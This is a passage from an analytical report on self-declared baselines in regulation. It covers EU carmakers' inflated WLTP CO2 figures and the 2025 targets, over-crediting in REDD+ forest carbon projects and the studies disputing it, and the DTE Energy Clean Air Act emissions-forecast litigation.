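The carmakers denied manipulation. Volkswagen ruled out any artificial increase for its brands and said that independent institutions carried out its tests. A spokesman for PSA, which made Peugeots and Citroëns, said there was "no cheating". The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) said that inflated figures were not an industry-wide problem. Most EU countries tax cars according to their CO2 emissions, so a high figure makes a car more expensive to own. Autovista24's *EU Commission wary of inflated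 CO2 levels in WLTP testing* (2018) quotes ACEA's argument that manufacturers could lose market share by over-declaring.

This is a fair point, but it shows only that inflation has a cost. In the simple model above, a higher cost reduces inflation without eliminating it. Raising a car's CO2 figure by a few per cent also may not move it into a higher tax band.

In *Ending the CO2 cheating* (2018), Transport & Environment used the same facts to argue the opposite. It reasoned that companies were extremely unlikely to have manipulated the tests without colluding, because high figures put a carmaker at a disadvantage. The rules only partly support this. The baseline for 2025 is an industry average, so a carmaker that inflates its figures shares the benefit with its rivals. Volvo had about 2.5% of the registrations that counted, and raising its figures by 5% would have lifted the baseline by only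 about 0.1%. Volkswagen's group had about a quarter, and the same increase would have lifted it by about 1.3%. But for 2021 to 2024, each carmaker's target depended on its own ratio of WLTP to NEDC figures, or that of the group it reported with, so even a small company could gain by acting alone.

Carmakers can also have an innocent reason to declare a high figure. Authorities later test cars from the production line, and a carmaker fails if its cars emit more than their certificates state. Since no two cars are identical, a cautious manufacturer leaves a margin. The WLTP rules require a margin of 1% if the manufacturer has run only one test, 0.5% after two and none after three. Carmakers and testing authorities were also still learning the new procedure.

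Chatzipanagi, Pavlovic and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of WLTP introduction on CO2 emissions from M1 and N1 vehicles*, looked at 166 families of similar vehicles that authorities approved in the first year of the WLTP. The declared figure was less than 5% above the measured one for about 70% of the families, between 5% and 10% above it for about a quarter, and more than 10% above it for 4%. Caution could well explain most of these margins, though it is less convincing for the largest. It does not explain testing a car with a depleted battery or a disabled start-stop system, because a carmaker that wants a margin can declare a higher figure.

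### Using measured figures

In their letter, the commissioners proposed basing the targets on measured figures, collecting those figures for all cars registered in 2020, and supervising the tests more closely. ACEA said it "generally agrees" with these changes, and the EU adopted them in two steps.

The first was *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043*, which the European Commission adopted in December 2018. Carmakers had to report a measured figure for every new car registered in 2020, and testers had to correct every result for changes in the battery's charge. Any technology that affects emissions and is meant to work during a test now had to be on in both tests, and automatic cars had to use the same driving mode in both. For manual cars, the regulation limited how far carmakers could depart from the standard gear changes. If an authority could not confirm that an earlier test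 had met these conditions, the carmaker had to correct the result or repeat the test.

The Commission also promised to watch for a less obvious way of raising figures. A carmaker may test only the highest-emitting version in a family of similar cars and use its figure for all of them. Chatzipanagi and colleagues found this in 18% of the 1,500 families in their wider sample. Suarez and colleagues examined the 2020 data but could not directly link this practice to large gaps between declared and measured figures.

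The second step was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019), which set the targets themselves. It defines the starting point for cars as

baseline = sum over carmakers of wᵢ × (measured WLTPᵢ ÷ NEDCᵢ) × 95

Here wᵢ is a carmaker's share of new registrations in 2021, and the two test figures are its averages for 2020. Carmakers that report together as a group count as one. An adjustment for vehicle weight changes the figure for each carmaker but cancels out in the average. The Volkswagen group, for example, had averages of 128.6 g/km on the WLTP and 112.2 on the NEDC. Its ratio of 1.146 gives about 108.9 g/km, which enters the average with a weight wᵢ of roughly a quarter.

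### The starting point and the remaining inflation

Suarez and colleagues calculated a starting point of 110.1 g/km from data on 11.4 million cars. They found that declared WLTP figures for 2020 averaged 129.3 g/km, 4.8% above the measured average of 123.4 g/km. The gap averaged less than 2% for Hyundai and Kia and more than 6% for Seat and Ford's German company. If the regulation had used declared figures, the starting point would have been about 115.4 g/km, and every later target except zero would have been looser.

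| Target | From measured figures (g/km) | From declared figures (g/km, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 starting point | 110.1 | 115.4 |
| 2025, 15% cut | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| 2030, 37.5% cut (2019 law) | 68.8 | 72.1 |
| 2030, 55% cut (2023 amendment) | 49.5 | 51.9 |
| 2035, 100% cut (2023 amendment) | 0 | 0 |

The average margin in 2020 was slightly larger than in the 2018 study, even though the Commission had exposed the problem and changed the baseline for 2025. This does not settle whether the margins reflected manipulation or caution, because the targets for 2021 to 2024 still used declared figures and carmakers still benefited from declaring high ones. A sharp fall in the margin in 2021, when high declared figures began to count against carmakers, would be much better evidence of manipulation, but outsiders could not easily check for one. *On the way to "real-world" CO2 values*, a 2020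 paper from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, criticized the public data for not separating measured figures from declared ones.

For four years the repair did not apply, and carmakers' targets were about 5 g/km looser than measured figures would have made them. Some inflation may also remain in the baseline for 2025 and 2030. Testing a car with a depleted battery raised both the measured and the declared figures, so if the later checks missed such a test, the 4.8% gap between the figures would not reveal it. The formula also still divides by the declared NEDC figure, so an unduly low result on that older test raises the baseline. This is defensible because the 95-gram limit had always applied to declared NEDC figures, and carmakers had to support those figures with a physical test or the Commission's simulation software.

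The corrected rule is slightly too strict for a cautious carmaker, because the baseline now uses measured figures while regulators still judge compliance by declared ones. A carmaker that keeps a 4.8% margin must bring its measured average down to about 89.3 g/km, 19% below the starting point, to declare 93.6 g/km. It can avoid most of the extra reduction by running more tests and declaring a smaller margin, so the rule now discourages carmakers from declaring high figures.

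The starting point, which is the 95-gram limit converted to WLTP terms, is also lower than the measured average for new cars in 2020, 123.4 g/km. Carmakers could meet the 2020 limit with higher average emissions because the rules let them leave out their highest-emitting 5% of cars and count very low-emission cars twice. The 2025 target of 93.6 g/km is therefore 15% below the starting point but 24% below the measured average for 2020. By 2023 the average had fallen to 107 g/km, an ICCT figure that Transport & Environment (2024) cites, so carmakers still had to cut emissions by 12.5% to reach the target.

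### Later changes to the targets

Later amendments kept the same starting point but changed how much it matters. Tightening the 2030 cut from 37.5% to 55% reduced the effect of a 4.8% error in the baseline from 3.3 g/km to 2.4 g/km. In June 2025 the EU gave carmakers more time by letting them meet their targets on average over 2025 to 2027, without loosening the average target. With equal sales each year and a target of 93.6 g/km, a carmaker could average 98 g/km in 2025 and 94 in 2026 if it then reached 88.8 in 2027.

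From 2035 the regulation allows only new cars that emit no CO2 from the exhaust, as ICCT (2025) notes in a brief on a proposed revision. A 100% cut gives zero from any baseline, so carmakers would gain nothing by inflating theirs. If legislators settled for a smaller cut, the 2020 figures would matter again, but only slightly. After a 90% cut, a 4.8% error in the baseline would change the target by about half a gram per kilometre.

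The European Commission now requires authorities to report cars whose emissions differ from the values on their certificates, and it takes the differences into account when it calculates a carmaker's average. It also collects fuel consumption data from devices on board cars, which it can use to check the laboratory figures. That data begins with cars first registered in 2021, a year after the cars used to set the baseline.

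## Forecasts of deforestation behind forest carbon credits

A project that protects tropical forest earns carbon credits for keeping deforestation below a forecast of how much forest people would have cleared without it. Under the methods that most existing projects used, the developer selling the credits also made the forecast, whereas the European carmakers' baseline came from laboratory tests that an inspector could repeat. Independent studies have found that many of these projects protected some forest but claimed several times more than they achieved.

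The projects are called REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. Companies and individuals buy the credits to offset their own emissions, and each credit is supposed to represent one tonne of CO2 that would otherwise have entered the atmosphere. Verra, the world's largest certifier of carbon credits, certified most of the projects discussed here under its Verified Carbon Standard (VCS).

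### How a forecast becomes credits

The number of credits comes from a subtraction:

credits = (forecast deforestation − observed deforestation) × CO2 per hectare − deductions

Satellites make observed deforestation fairly easy to check, but the forecast is much harder to check and worth a lot of money. VCS 934, a project in the Democratic Republic of Congo, put the carbon in its forest at about 877 tonnes of CO2 per hectare, so each extra hectare of forecast deforestation was worth up to 877 credits. Developers also estimate some of the deductions, including the one for leakage, which is clearing that moves elsewhere when a project protects a forest. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 75 projects that deducted about 7% for leakage on average. Another study put average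 leakage in the forest sector at almost 40%.

West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, examined the four Verra-approved forecasting methods that most projects used. A project site is almost entirely forest, so little of it has been cleared before. The developer therefore picks a larger reference area, measures how fast people have cleared it, projects that rate forward and applies it to the site.

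Three of the methods require the reference area to resemble the site within set margins, in features such as slope and elevation. The fourth, which VCS 934 used, sets no margins. VCS 934's reference area was about 650 kilometres away, apparently in a more populated region closer to large markets.

The choice of past period affects the forecast because clearing rates change. In the Brazilian Amazon, deforestation fell sharply between 2004 and 2012 after the government acted against it, so forecasts based on earlier rates were probably too high. The developer may also be able to choose between projecting the past average, which keeps the rate flat, and projecting a fitted trend, which can make it rise.

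Two of the methods then use a risk map to estimate how much of the expected clearing would fall inside the project. An algorithm ranks each patch of land by how likely people are to clear it and assigns the expected clearing to the riskiest patches first. The choice of algorithm can greatly change the estimate. For VCS 1112 in Brazil, West and colleagues applied the same method with two algorithms and got forecasts of 320 and 8,713 hectares of clearing over the first five years.

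Developers have to test their maps of predicted deforestation against past clearing, but auditors have accepted maps that scored poorly. An earlier review covered nine projects, all of which had passed their audits. The best scored 11.7% and three scored below 1%, on a scale where 100% means that the map predicted every cleared patch correctly. Early versions of the two methods had required at least 40%, though high scores are rare in this kind of modelling.

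To see how much the choice of method matters, West and colleagues made seven forecasts for each of four certified projects.

| Project and end of period | Lowest forecast (hectares) | Highest forecast (hectares) | Developer's forecast (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCS 1112, Brazil, 2018 | 363 | 8,713 | 4,547 |
| VCS 944, Peru, 2017 | 3,092 | 77,943 | 26,528 |
| VCS 934, DR Congo, 2020 | 11,271 | 60,512 | 66,896 |
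| VCS 1396, Colombia, 2020 | 931 | 3,166 | 8,735 |

The highest forecast was on average more than 14 times the lowest, and 23 of the 28 were below the developer's own figure. The comparison with the developers' figures is inexact, partly because the researchers used different forest data and gave VCS 934 a reference area around the project instead of the distant one. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group critical of offsets, funded the work. The experiment shows how much a developer could change a forecast using approved methods, but it cannot show that any developer chose a method to change its forecast.

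### A Tanzanian forecast that rose from 21 to 547 hectares

*The REDD controversy* (2024), a commentary by the carbon credit rating company Calyx Global, reports figures for VCS 1900, a project in Tanzania whose developer forecast a steep rise in clearing. Satellite data showed the project area losing about 7 hectares a year before the project. The developer forecast losses of 21 hectares for 2017 and 547 for 2020. These figures cover only wooded land, and the developer's forecast that included shrubbier land was much higher.

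The satellite data may miss much of the clearing in this part of Africa, perhaps four hectares in every five. To adjust for this, the last column below starts at 35 hectares. It also assumes that clearing grows by a quarter each year, faster than in any of the six years before the project.

| Year | Developer's forecast (hectares) | Past rate continued | Five times the past rate, growing 25% a year |
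|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 21 | 7 | 35 |
| 2018 | 67 | 7 | 44 |
| 2019 | 257 | 7 | 55 |
| 2020 | 547 | 7 | 68 |
| Total | 892 | 28 | 202 |

If people kept clearing 7 hectares a year, the project could claim to have saved 864 hectares in four years without changing anything. Even the generous estimate in the last column is less than a quarter of the developer's total.

The rate of clearing at the site had not increased in the four years before the project. A new road or settlement could still justify a steep forecast, but Calyx Global does not report the developer's reasons.

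### Synthetic controls and the 6% result

Researchers who evaluate a project afterwards can see what happened to similar forest that no project protected, which its developer could not know in advance. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for projects in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. For each site they built a synthetic control, a weighted average of unprotected areas that together had lost forest at about the same rate as the site before the project began.

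The researchers started with project-sized circles of land placed at random across the country. They favoured circles where past clearing resembled clearing in the 10 kilometres around the project, and looked for similar features such as slope and tree cover. Then they chose the weights that best reproduced the site's own history.

Suppose a site lost 10, 12 and 14 hectares of forest in the three years before its project. One unprotected area lost 4, 8 and 12 hectares in those years, and another lost 16 each year. Giving each area a weight of one half reproduces the site's losses exactly. In the project's first year the two areas lose 14 and 20 hectares, so the synthetic control loses 17. If the site loses 11, the project has saved about 6 hectares. A developer who had forecast a loss of 40 hectares would claim to have saved 29.

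This method accounts for changes that a forecast misses. If the price of beef falls and ranchers clear less land everywhere, the control areas lose less forest too, so the project gets no credit for the reduction caused by lower prices.

The final version of the study appeared in *Science* in August 2023. It covered 26 sites, according to the environmental news service Mongabay, and 18 had published enough information about their forecasts to compare credits. Those forecasts would have allowed about 89 million credits. Measured against the synthetic controls, only 6.1% of the credits matched real reductions in emissions. About 68% came from projects that had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest from projects that had reduced it by less than they claimed.

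### What the critics said

Verra replied a day after publication. In *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), it objected to the sample, the satellite data and the choice of control areas. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) made similar objections in more detail in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* and called for the study to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one listed an affiliation with a Verra advisory group. West has also worked in the industry, as a project developer and auditor.

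The complaint about the sample is correct but limited. The study analysed 24 of Verra's roughly 100 registered projects, all in six countries the researchers selected, so its 6% figure cannot be generalised to REDD+ as a whole.

The satellite data raise a harder problem. The study used a global map of forest loss whose makers warn against measuring areas by simply counting its pixels. If the map detects only some real clearing and also marks some standing forest as cleared, it shrinks the difference between a project and its control:

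measured difference = true difference × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In one study of drier African countries, the map detected 19% of clearing and wrongly flagged 8% of stable forest as cleared, so a true difference of 100 hectares in clearing would appear as 11. The map's makers report rates of 83% and 0.2% in wet tropical forest, where the same difference would appear as 83.

Mitchard and colleagues also found two calculation errors in the study. It compared real reductions with the 89 million credits that developers had forecast, but the projects issued only 65 million. It also used the wrong deforestation figures to convert hectares into credits. Correcting both errors raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%, and allowing for the map's errors in wet forest raises it to about 12%. The correction is much larger for Africa and could overturn the African results, which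 are the least reliable part of the study.

Some of the control areas were poor matches. For VCS 934, a project in dense rainforest, three of the four controls were in savanna and the fourth was over 600 kilometres away. *Response to West et al. (2023)*, by the forest project developer Permian Global, found that the most heavily weighted control for a project in Colombia's Pacific mountains was 900 kilometres away in the Amazon. The West et al. study also left out distance to roads, which earlier research had identified as the best guide to the risk of clearing.

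West's team had tested whether each control kept tracking its site in the last years before the project. A control passed if the gap between them stayed below 0.5% of the project's area. But some sites had lost less than 0.5% of their forest in total, so a control could show more than double the true loss and still pass. When Mitchard and colleagues applied two stricter tests, 24 of 30 sites failed at least one. Removing one filter from the method reversed the result for seven sites.

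These are serious faults in the estimates for individual projects, but they do not make the developers' forecasts any better. The reference area for VCS 934 was as far away as the control that the critics rejected. The critics also cited VCS 1900 as an example of a bad control, because before the project the control was losing about 18 hectares a year and the site only 7. That error would make the project look more effective than it was. Calyx Global pointed out that the rebuttal never defended the original forecasts, and argued that it hardly matters whether 6% or 10% of the credits were real.

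### What later studies found

*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied synthetic controls to 52 projects in 12 countries. Actual forest preservation supported only 13.2% of the projects' credits, according to the science magazine Eos.

The fullest comparison so far, *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026), combined six evaluations of 44 projects, nearly half of the projects producing credits by 2020. West co-authored the paper and led two of the six evaluations, so it is not a fully independent check on his work. On average across the evaluations, 36 of the 44 projects had reduced deforestation, though the reduction was statistically significant for only 12. Together, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided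 deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5).

The average project claimed about four times too much, a far smaller excess than the total suggests. The University of Cambridge's summary of the study, *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*, attributes much of the total excess to nine projects that issued large numbers of credits. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru claimed less than they had achieved.

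Swinfield and colleagues also tested the complaint about satellite data by comparing the developers' maps of 36 project areas with a European map that several of the evaluations used. The European map showed more deforestation, a median of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17% on the developers' maps. Missed clearing therefore seems unlikely to explain the excess credits in general. But West's 2023 study used a different map, and Swinfield and colleagues could not compare the maps for reference areas because developers had not reported deforestation rates there.

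Reference areas were part of the problem. In the 17 projects that had mapped theirs, the reference areas were on average easier to reach than the project sites and had less forest. The reference area for VCS 958 in Peru was right next to the project, yet it took an average of 13.8 hours to reach, compared with 25.5 hours for the project. Across the 17 projects, reference areas lost a median of 0.69% of their forest a year, compared with 0.41% for well-matched control areas, although with so few projects this difference was not statistically significant.

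A modest error in the baseline can cause a large error in the credits. Suppose a project loses 0.3% of its forest a year and comparable forest loses 0.4%, so the project saves 0.1% a year. If its baseline comes from a reference area that loses 0.7%, the project claims to save 0.4%. That claim is four times the true saving, although the baseline is less than twice the correct rate.

Verra also had a more fundamental objection to all such comparisons. It argued that developers choose forests because they are under threat, so controls matched to a site's low past deforestation may understate its future risk. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, calculated how strong such hidden threats would have to be to justify the projects' claims. They compared claims with estimates for 23 projects,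 which together had claimed 3.9 times too much, although five had claimed too little. A hidden factor as strong as the best measured predictor, travel time to the nearest town, would justify the claims of only five more projects.

A factor three times as strong would leave only six of the 23 with excessive claims, so the conclusion depends on how plausible such a factor is. The researchers know of no factor that strong. The sample was also mostly from the Americas, so it provides little evidence about African projects such as VCS 1900.

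### Manipulation, bad models or adverse selection

The evaluations show that forecasts were too high but not why. West and colleagues gave three possible reasons in 2023: developers may have relied on alarming past trends that no longer applied, forecasts stayed fixed for ten years while conditions changed, and some developers may have inflated their forecasts to sell more credits. The first two, both honest errors, are quite convincing for Brazil, where deforestation fell unexpectedly, but less so for the six countries in the 2023 study, which had no similar national decline.

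Most of the errors favour the developers. Dishonest forecasts could explain this, but so could adverse selection, because REDD+ is voluntary. A developer can forecast honestly from regional averages and still receive unearned credits by picking a remote forest that nobody was going to clear. West and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers know more about their sites than certifiers do, which makes this kind of selection more likely.

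Comparing satellite images cannot show whether developers inflated their forecasts deliberately. In the Rumford case, investigators had records of the generator's output and testimony about why the mill had reduced it. The equivalent evidence for a forest carbon project would be a developer's files showing that it had tried several reference areas or models and kept the one with the highest forecast. Without such files, the evidence shows only that developers had the means and a motive to inflate their forecasts, and that many forecasts were badly wrong.

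At least one developer forecast deforestation much better. The Suruí project, on indigenous land in Brazil, used local knowledge and a properly tested model. Of 12 project baselines in the Brazilian Amazon, only Suruí's followed a trend similar to that of its synthetic control. The project later collapsed as illegal miners and ranchers moved in. A good forecast therefore does not guarantee that a project will protect its forest, and other projects have protected forest despite bad forecasts.

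### Baselines set for a whole region

In November 2023 Verra released a method called VM0048 to replace the older ones. Independent contractors now map deforestation risk across a whole jurisdiction, such as a province, and the baseline uses the average rate of past deforestation there. Developers no longer choose a reference area or build the forecast. If a province has been losing 10,000 hectares a year and the map assigns 0.5% of the expected clearing to a project's land, the project's baseline is 50 hectares a year. Calyx Global notes that the new method also shortens the crediting period from ten years to six, because past deforestation becomes a less reliable predictor over time.

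A flat average rules out a curve like that of VCS 1900, and independent mapping removes most of the choices that made the older forecasts differ so much. In their 2024 study, West and colleagues called the method a substantial improvement but pointed out that the developer still chooses the site. If local people know that a swamp is useless for farming but the map marks it as at risk of deforestation, a developer can put a project there and collect credits for leaving it alone.

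Something similar happened in California, where the regulator gives credits to managed forests that hold more carbon than a regional average. *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits* describes how developers placed projects on land whose tree species were unlike those used to calculate the average. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* estimates that about 29% of the credits it analysed were excessive. That error is much smaller than the one in REDD+, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two schemes reward different things.

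There is still little evidence on how VM0048 performs. The REDD+ evaluations described above all cover projects under older methods, and the University of Cambridge reported in April 2026 that major delays had kept the new generation of methods from coming fully into use.

The main remaining dispute is whether any forecast should determine credits. VM0048 still fixes its baseline in advance, so the baseline stays the same even if a new government cracks down on clearing or the price of soya collapses. Swinfield and colleagues want certifiers to issue credits only after comparing a project with similar unprotected forest over the same years. Developers would carry more financial risk, because they could not know in advance how many credits they would receive. Suitable forest for comparison may also be scarce, and a developer could have it cleared to make its own project look better.

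Permian Global proposed comparing the methods by using each one to estimate deforestation in forests that have no project. The actual deforestation in those forests is the true counterfactual, so anyone could measure each method's error before any credits depended on it.

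## Power plants that predict their own emissions under US clean air law

In March 2010 the Michigan utility DTE Energy forecast that a coal-fired generating unit would emit up to 7,797 more tons of pollution a year after a $65 million overhaul. DTE attributed the whole increase to demand for electricity. Under federal rules, this meant that the overhaul caused no increase, so DTE began work without a permit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued, and the main dispute was whether a regulator may question a company's forecast before anyone can measure the outcome. Unlike a forest developer's forecast, which determines how many credits it can sell, DTE's determined whether an expensive part of the law applied to its plant at all.

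### When an old plant needs a permit

In 1977 Congress added New Source Review to the Clean Air Act. The programme requires owners to get a permit before they build a large new source of air pollution, and to install modern pollution controls if they need a permit. Congress exempted existing plants until their owners modified them in a way that increased emissions.

The exemption can be worth a great deal. DTE was spending $1.7 billion on pollution controls at its plant in Monroe, Michigan, according to *USA v. DTE Energy* (Rogers and Batchelder, 2013), a decision by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. EPA's expert estimated that the controls would cut one unit's sulphur dioxide emissions by at least 95% and its nitrogen oxide emissions by at least 90%. An owner can replace worn parts and keep the exemption indefinitely, as long as no replacement raises emissions.

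EPA originally compared a plant's past emissions with the most it could emit after a change. In 1990 an appeals court rejected this test for power plants because EPA had assumed that they would run continuously. Since 1992 power companies have been allowed to forecast their actual emissions instead, and EPA later extended this option to other industries.

In *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements*, a memorandum he wrote as head of EPA, Pruitt (2017) quotes the rules for the forecast. A power company starts with the unit's emissions over 24 consecutive months in the five years before the project. It then forecasts the unit's highest annual emissions in the five years after the project, or ten years for some projects that add capacity. Finally, it excludes any future emissions that the unit could have accommodated during those 24 months and that are unrelated to the project.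 Lawyers call this the demand growth exclusion, because growing demand for electricity is the most common reason to use it.

counted increase = forecast emissions − past emissions − excluded emissions

If the counted increase is at least 40 tons a year of either sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides, the project needs a permit unless cuts elsewhere at the plant offset it. If the increase is between 20 and 40 tons, the operator must report its calculations and monitor emissions for at least five years. If the increase is below 20 tons only because of the exclusion, the operator just has to keep a record.

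Past emissions plus excluded emissions form a projected baseline, the operator's estimate of what the unit would emit without the project. The operator forecasts both this baseline and the outcome, whereas with forest projects, satellites at least measure the outcome before anyone issues credits. A high baseline makes the project's effect look small.

### How the exclusion can decide the result

Suppose a coal unit emits 1.5 tons of sulphur dioxide for every hour it runs. Before an overhaul, it could have run for 7,000 hours a year but ran for only 6,000 because demand was weak, so it emitted 9,000 tons. The overhaul will reduce breakdowns and make the unit available for 7,300 hours. The operator expects it to run for 6,800 hours in its busiest year afterwards and emit 10,200 tons. This 1,200-ton increase is thirty times the threshold.

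The old unit could have run for 6,800 hours, so it could have accommodated the extra emissions. Whether those emissions are unrelated to the overhaul depends on how long the unit would have run without the overhaul, which the operator has to estimate.

| Estimated hours without the overhaul | Excluded emissions (tons) | Counted increase (tons) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,800 | 1,200 | 0 | No permit; keep a record |
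| 6,780 | 1,170 | 30 | No permit; report and monitor |
| 6,770 | 1,155 | 45 | Permit and modern controls |
| 6,400 | 600 | 600 | Permit and modern controls |

A difference of ten hours in the estimate decides whether the operator has to install the controls. Nobody can forecast a power plant's running time that precisely, so even an honest estimate could easily fall on the wrong side of the threshold. A dishonest operator may need to change an assumption only slightly to avoid the controls.

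### The overhaul at Monroe

In spring 2010, about 600 construction workers replaced boiler tubing and other equipment in Unit 2 of Monroe, the largest coal-fired plant in Michigan. The day before work began, DTE sent its forecast to the state's environmental regulator. It had used PROMOD, a computer model that uses inputs such as fuel prices and outage rates to predict how much a unit will run. DTE expected emissions to peak in 2013, with nitrogen oxides 4,096 tons and sulphur dioxide 3,701 tons above their past levels, but it then excluded both increases in full.

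Each increase was roughly a hundred times the threshold, so DTE could avoid a permit only by attributing about 99% of each one to causes other than the overhaul, such as demand.

DTE's letter to the state contained no figures to support the exclusion. When EPA asked for more information, DTE said it expected demand and energy costs to rise. It also had an outage planned for Unit 1 in 2013 and none for Unit 2, so Unit 2 would have to make up part of the lost output. A DTE vice president later said the company expected the price of coal relative to natural gas to increase demand for its coal plants.

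EPA's expert, Philip Hayet, ran DTE's model with and without the effects of the overhaul, keeping every other input the same. EPA argued from this comparison that the overhaul accounted for much of the increase, because Unit 2 would break down less often. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that had joined the case, pointed to a forecast that DTE had made with the same model and given to the state's utility regulator. The forecast showed lower demand across DTE's system in each of the five years after the project than in each of the five years before.

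DTE's point about Unit 1 is reasonable, since an outage there would have made Unit 2 run more whether or not DTE overhauled it. The claim that the overhaul itself would have had almost no effect is harder to believe. In the Sixth Circuit's second decision, *United States v. DTE Energy* (Daughtrey, Batchelder and Rogers, 2017), Judge Martha Craig Daughtrey noted that breakdowns had kept Unit 2 out of service almost 20% of the time and that the work would let it run for at least 12 more days a year. Those days would increase its running time by about 4%, which is already 40 tons for a unit that emits 1,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Monroe's forecast increases alone were several thousand tons.

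DTE replied that before the overhaul the unit had been available for more hours than the company expected to use afterward, so the extra days might have made no difference. Daughtrey wrote that the unit had already been running whenever it could. No trial settled this disagreement.

### The judges' disagreement

In 2011 a federal district court in Detroit ruled that EPA had sued too early and could act only if monitoring later showed an increase in emissions. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in March 2013 by two votes to one. Judge Rogers wrote for the majority that EPA may make operators follow the rules for forecasts. It could act, for example, against an operator that used the wrong past period or a threshold of 400 tons instead of 40. But he wrote that EPA may not "second-guess" the forecast itself, because operators would then effectively need its approval before they could build.

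Judge Alice Batchelder dissented. She thought there was nothing left to decide because DTE had reported that Unit 2's emissions fell in 2011. She also found the majority's distinction unworkable. If EPA could ask a court to stop construction because its expert disagreed with the operator's, she argued, that would amount to requiring prior approval, except that EPA would sue the operator instead of the operator suing EPA.

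The district court took Rogers's remark about second-guessing literally, gave DTE's forecast only a "surface review" and ruled for the company again in March 2014. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling too, in January 2017, but each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion. Daughtrey thought that EPA could examine the reasons for an exclusion and that DTE had given almost none. She described the company's calculation as subtracting 7,797 tons for demand growth from 7,797 tons to get zero.

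Rogers, who had written the 2013 decision, now sided with DTE. He reasoned that the company had made a forecast and considered the required information, and that no rule required it to run its model Hayet's way. He distinguished misinterpreting information from failing to consider it. Batchelder still preferred DTE's position but believed that the 2013 decision allowed EPA's challenge, so she reluctantly voted with Daughtrey. Jaffe (2017), in *The NSR Regulations Still Make No Sense*, complained that the result rested on the opinion of a single judge. How far EPA may question a forecast therefore remained unsettled. According to Daughtrey, though, all three judges accepted that under the 2013 decision, low emissions afterwards could not excuse a forecast that broke the rules.

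### Certainty for operators or control for EPA

Operators want to know before they start work whether they need a permit, and the regulations explicitly let a power company begin construction without waiting for EPA's decision. A company's engineers also know its plant and market better than an agency does. Rogers warned in 2013 that if companies had to defend every forecast, they would hesitate to make changes, including some that would improve air quality.

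He also thought operators had good reason to be cautious. If a project turns out to raise emissions, its owner faces large fines and has to add controls in a second project, which almost certainly costs more than adding them in the first. *Industry Notches Another New Source Review Victory* (2014), by DTE's law firm, Hunton, emphasizes that the case was the first in EPA's enforcement campaign to target a power plant project when both the company's forecast and its later emissions showed no significant increase.

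EPA answered that deferring to operators would make New Source Review voluntary for existing plants. The company that would have to pay for the controls would also decide whether it needed them. Waiting for measurements also undermines a programme meant to work before construction, and controls fitted later do not remove pollution already in the air. Schoonover (2015), in *United States v. DTE Energy Co*, argued that even the 2013 decision was flawed because it limited EPA to narrow procedural grounds.

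The operators have a good case against compulsory approval, but a weaker one against any review of the exclusion. In the example above, the exclusion is the only number in dispute, and a regulator who can check only the threshold and the arithmetic would never question it. EPA could require every operator that uses a model to run it with and without the project and keep both results. The operator would still make the forecast, but EPA could see the assumptions behind it. As Rogers pointed out, no rule required this in 2010, and that gap is a reason for EPA to write one.

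### What later measurements can prove

Unit 2 emitted less in 2011 and 2012 than before the overhaul. Batchelder thought this proved DTE right, but it is weak evidence that the forecast was sound, because other factors were holding emissions down. Demand for electricity fell, and EPA noted that DTE was deliberately managing the cost of power from Unit 2 to keep its emissions from increasing. Soon after EPA sued, the district court had also ordered DTE not to run the unit more than it had before the overhaul.

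The fall in demand also undermines part of DTE's reasoning, because the company had excluded 7,797 tons on the expectation that demand would rise. Its forecast that the project would cause no increase may still have been correct, but low total emissions cannot confirm its explanation.

An operator can attribute a measured rise in emissions to demand, just as it can a forecast rise, so measurement would not remove the ambiguity. Separating the project's effect requires estimating how much the unit would have run in the same market without the project, which nobody can measure even years later.

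The operator in the example could also wait, holding its unit to 6,000 hours a year for five years, reporting 9,000 tons each time, and then running it for 6,900 hours in the sixth year. EPA presumes that increases after five years are unrelated to the project. In 2013 Rogers dismissed this worry, partly because EPA can overcome the presumption by showing that the old unit could not have handled the increase. EPA could show this if the unit ran for 7,200 hours, since the old one was available for only 7,000, but at 6,900 hours EPA would need other evidence.

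An owner can legitimately hold down a unit's emissions by deliberately running it less, because, as Rogers pointed out, the law aims to prevent increases. But a forecast that relies on the owner's restraint is effectively a promise, and EPA decided in 2002 that it did not need to make such forecasts enforceable.

### The settlement and the rules in 2026

The Supreme Court declined to hear DTE's appeal, according to Earthjustice's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines Review of DTE Energy Air Pollution Case*, and in May 2020 the company agreed to settle. S&P Global (2020) reported a fine of $1.8 million and $5.5 million to replace buses. EPA announced that DTE had also agreed to install controls or switch to natural gas at four other power stations and to meet enforceable emission limits at Monroe. DTE had fitted modern controls to Unit 2 before the settlement. EPA can check compliance with the Monroe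 limits by measurement, but no court decided whether DTE's original forecast had broken the rules.

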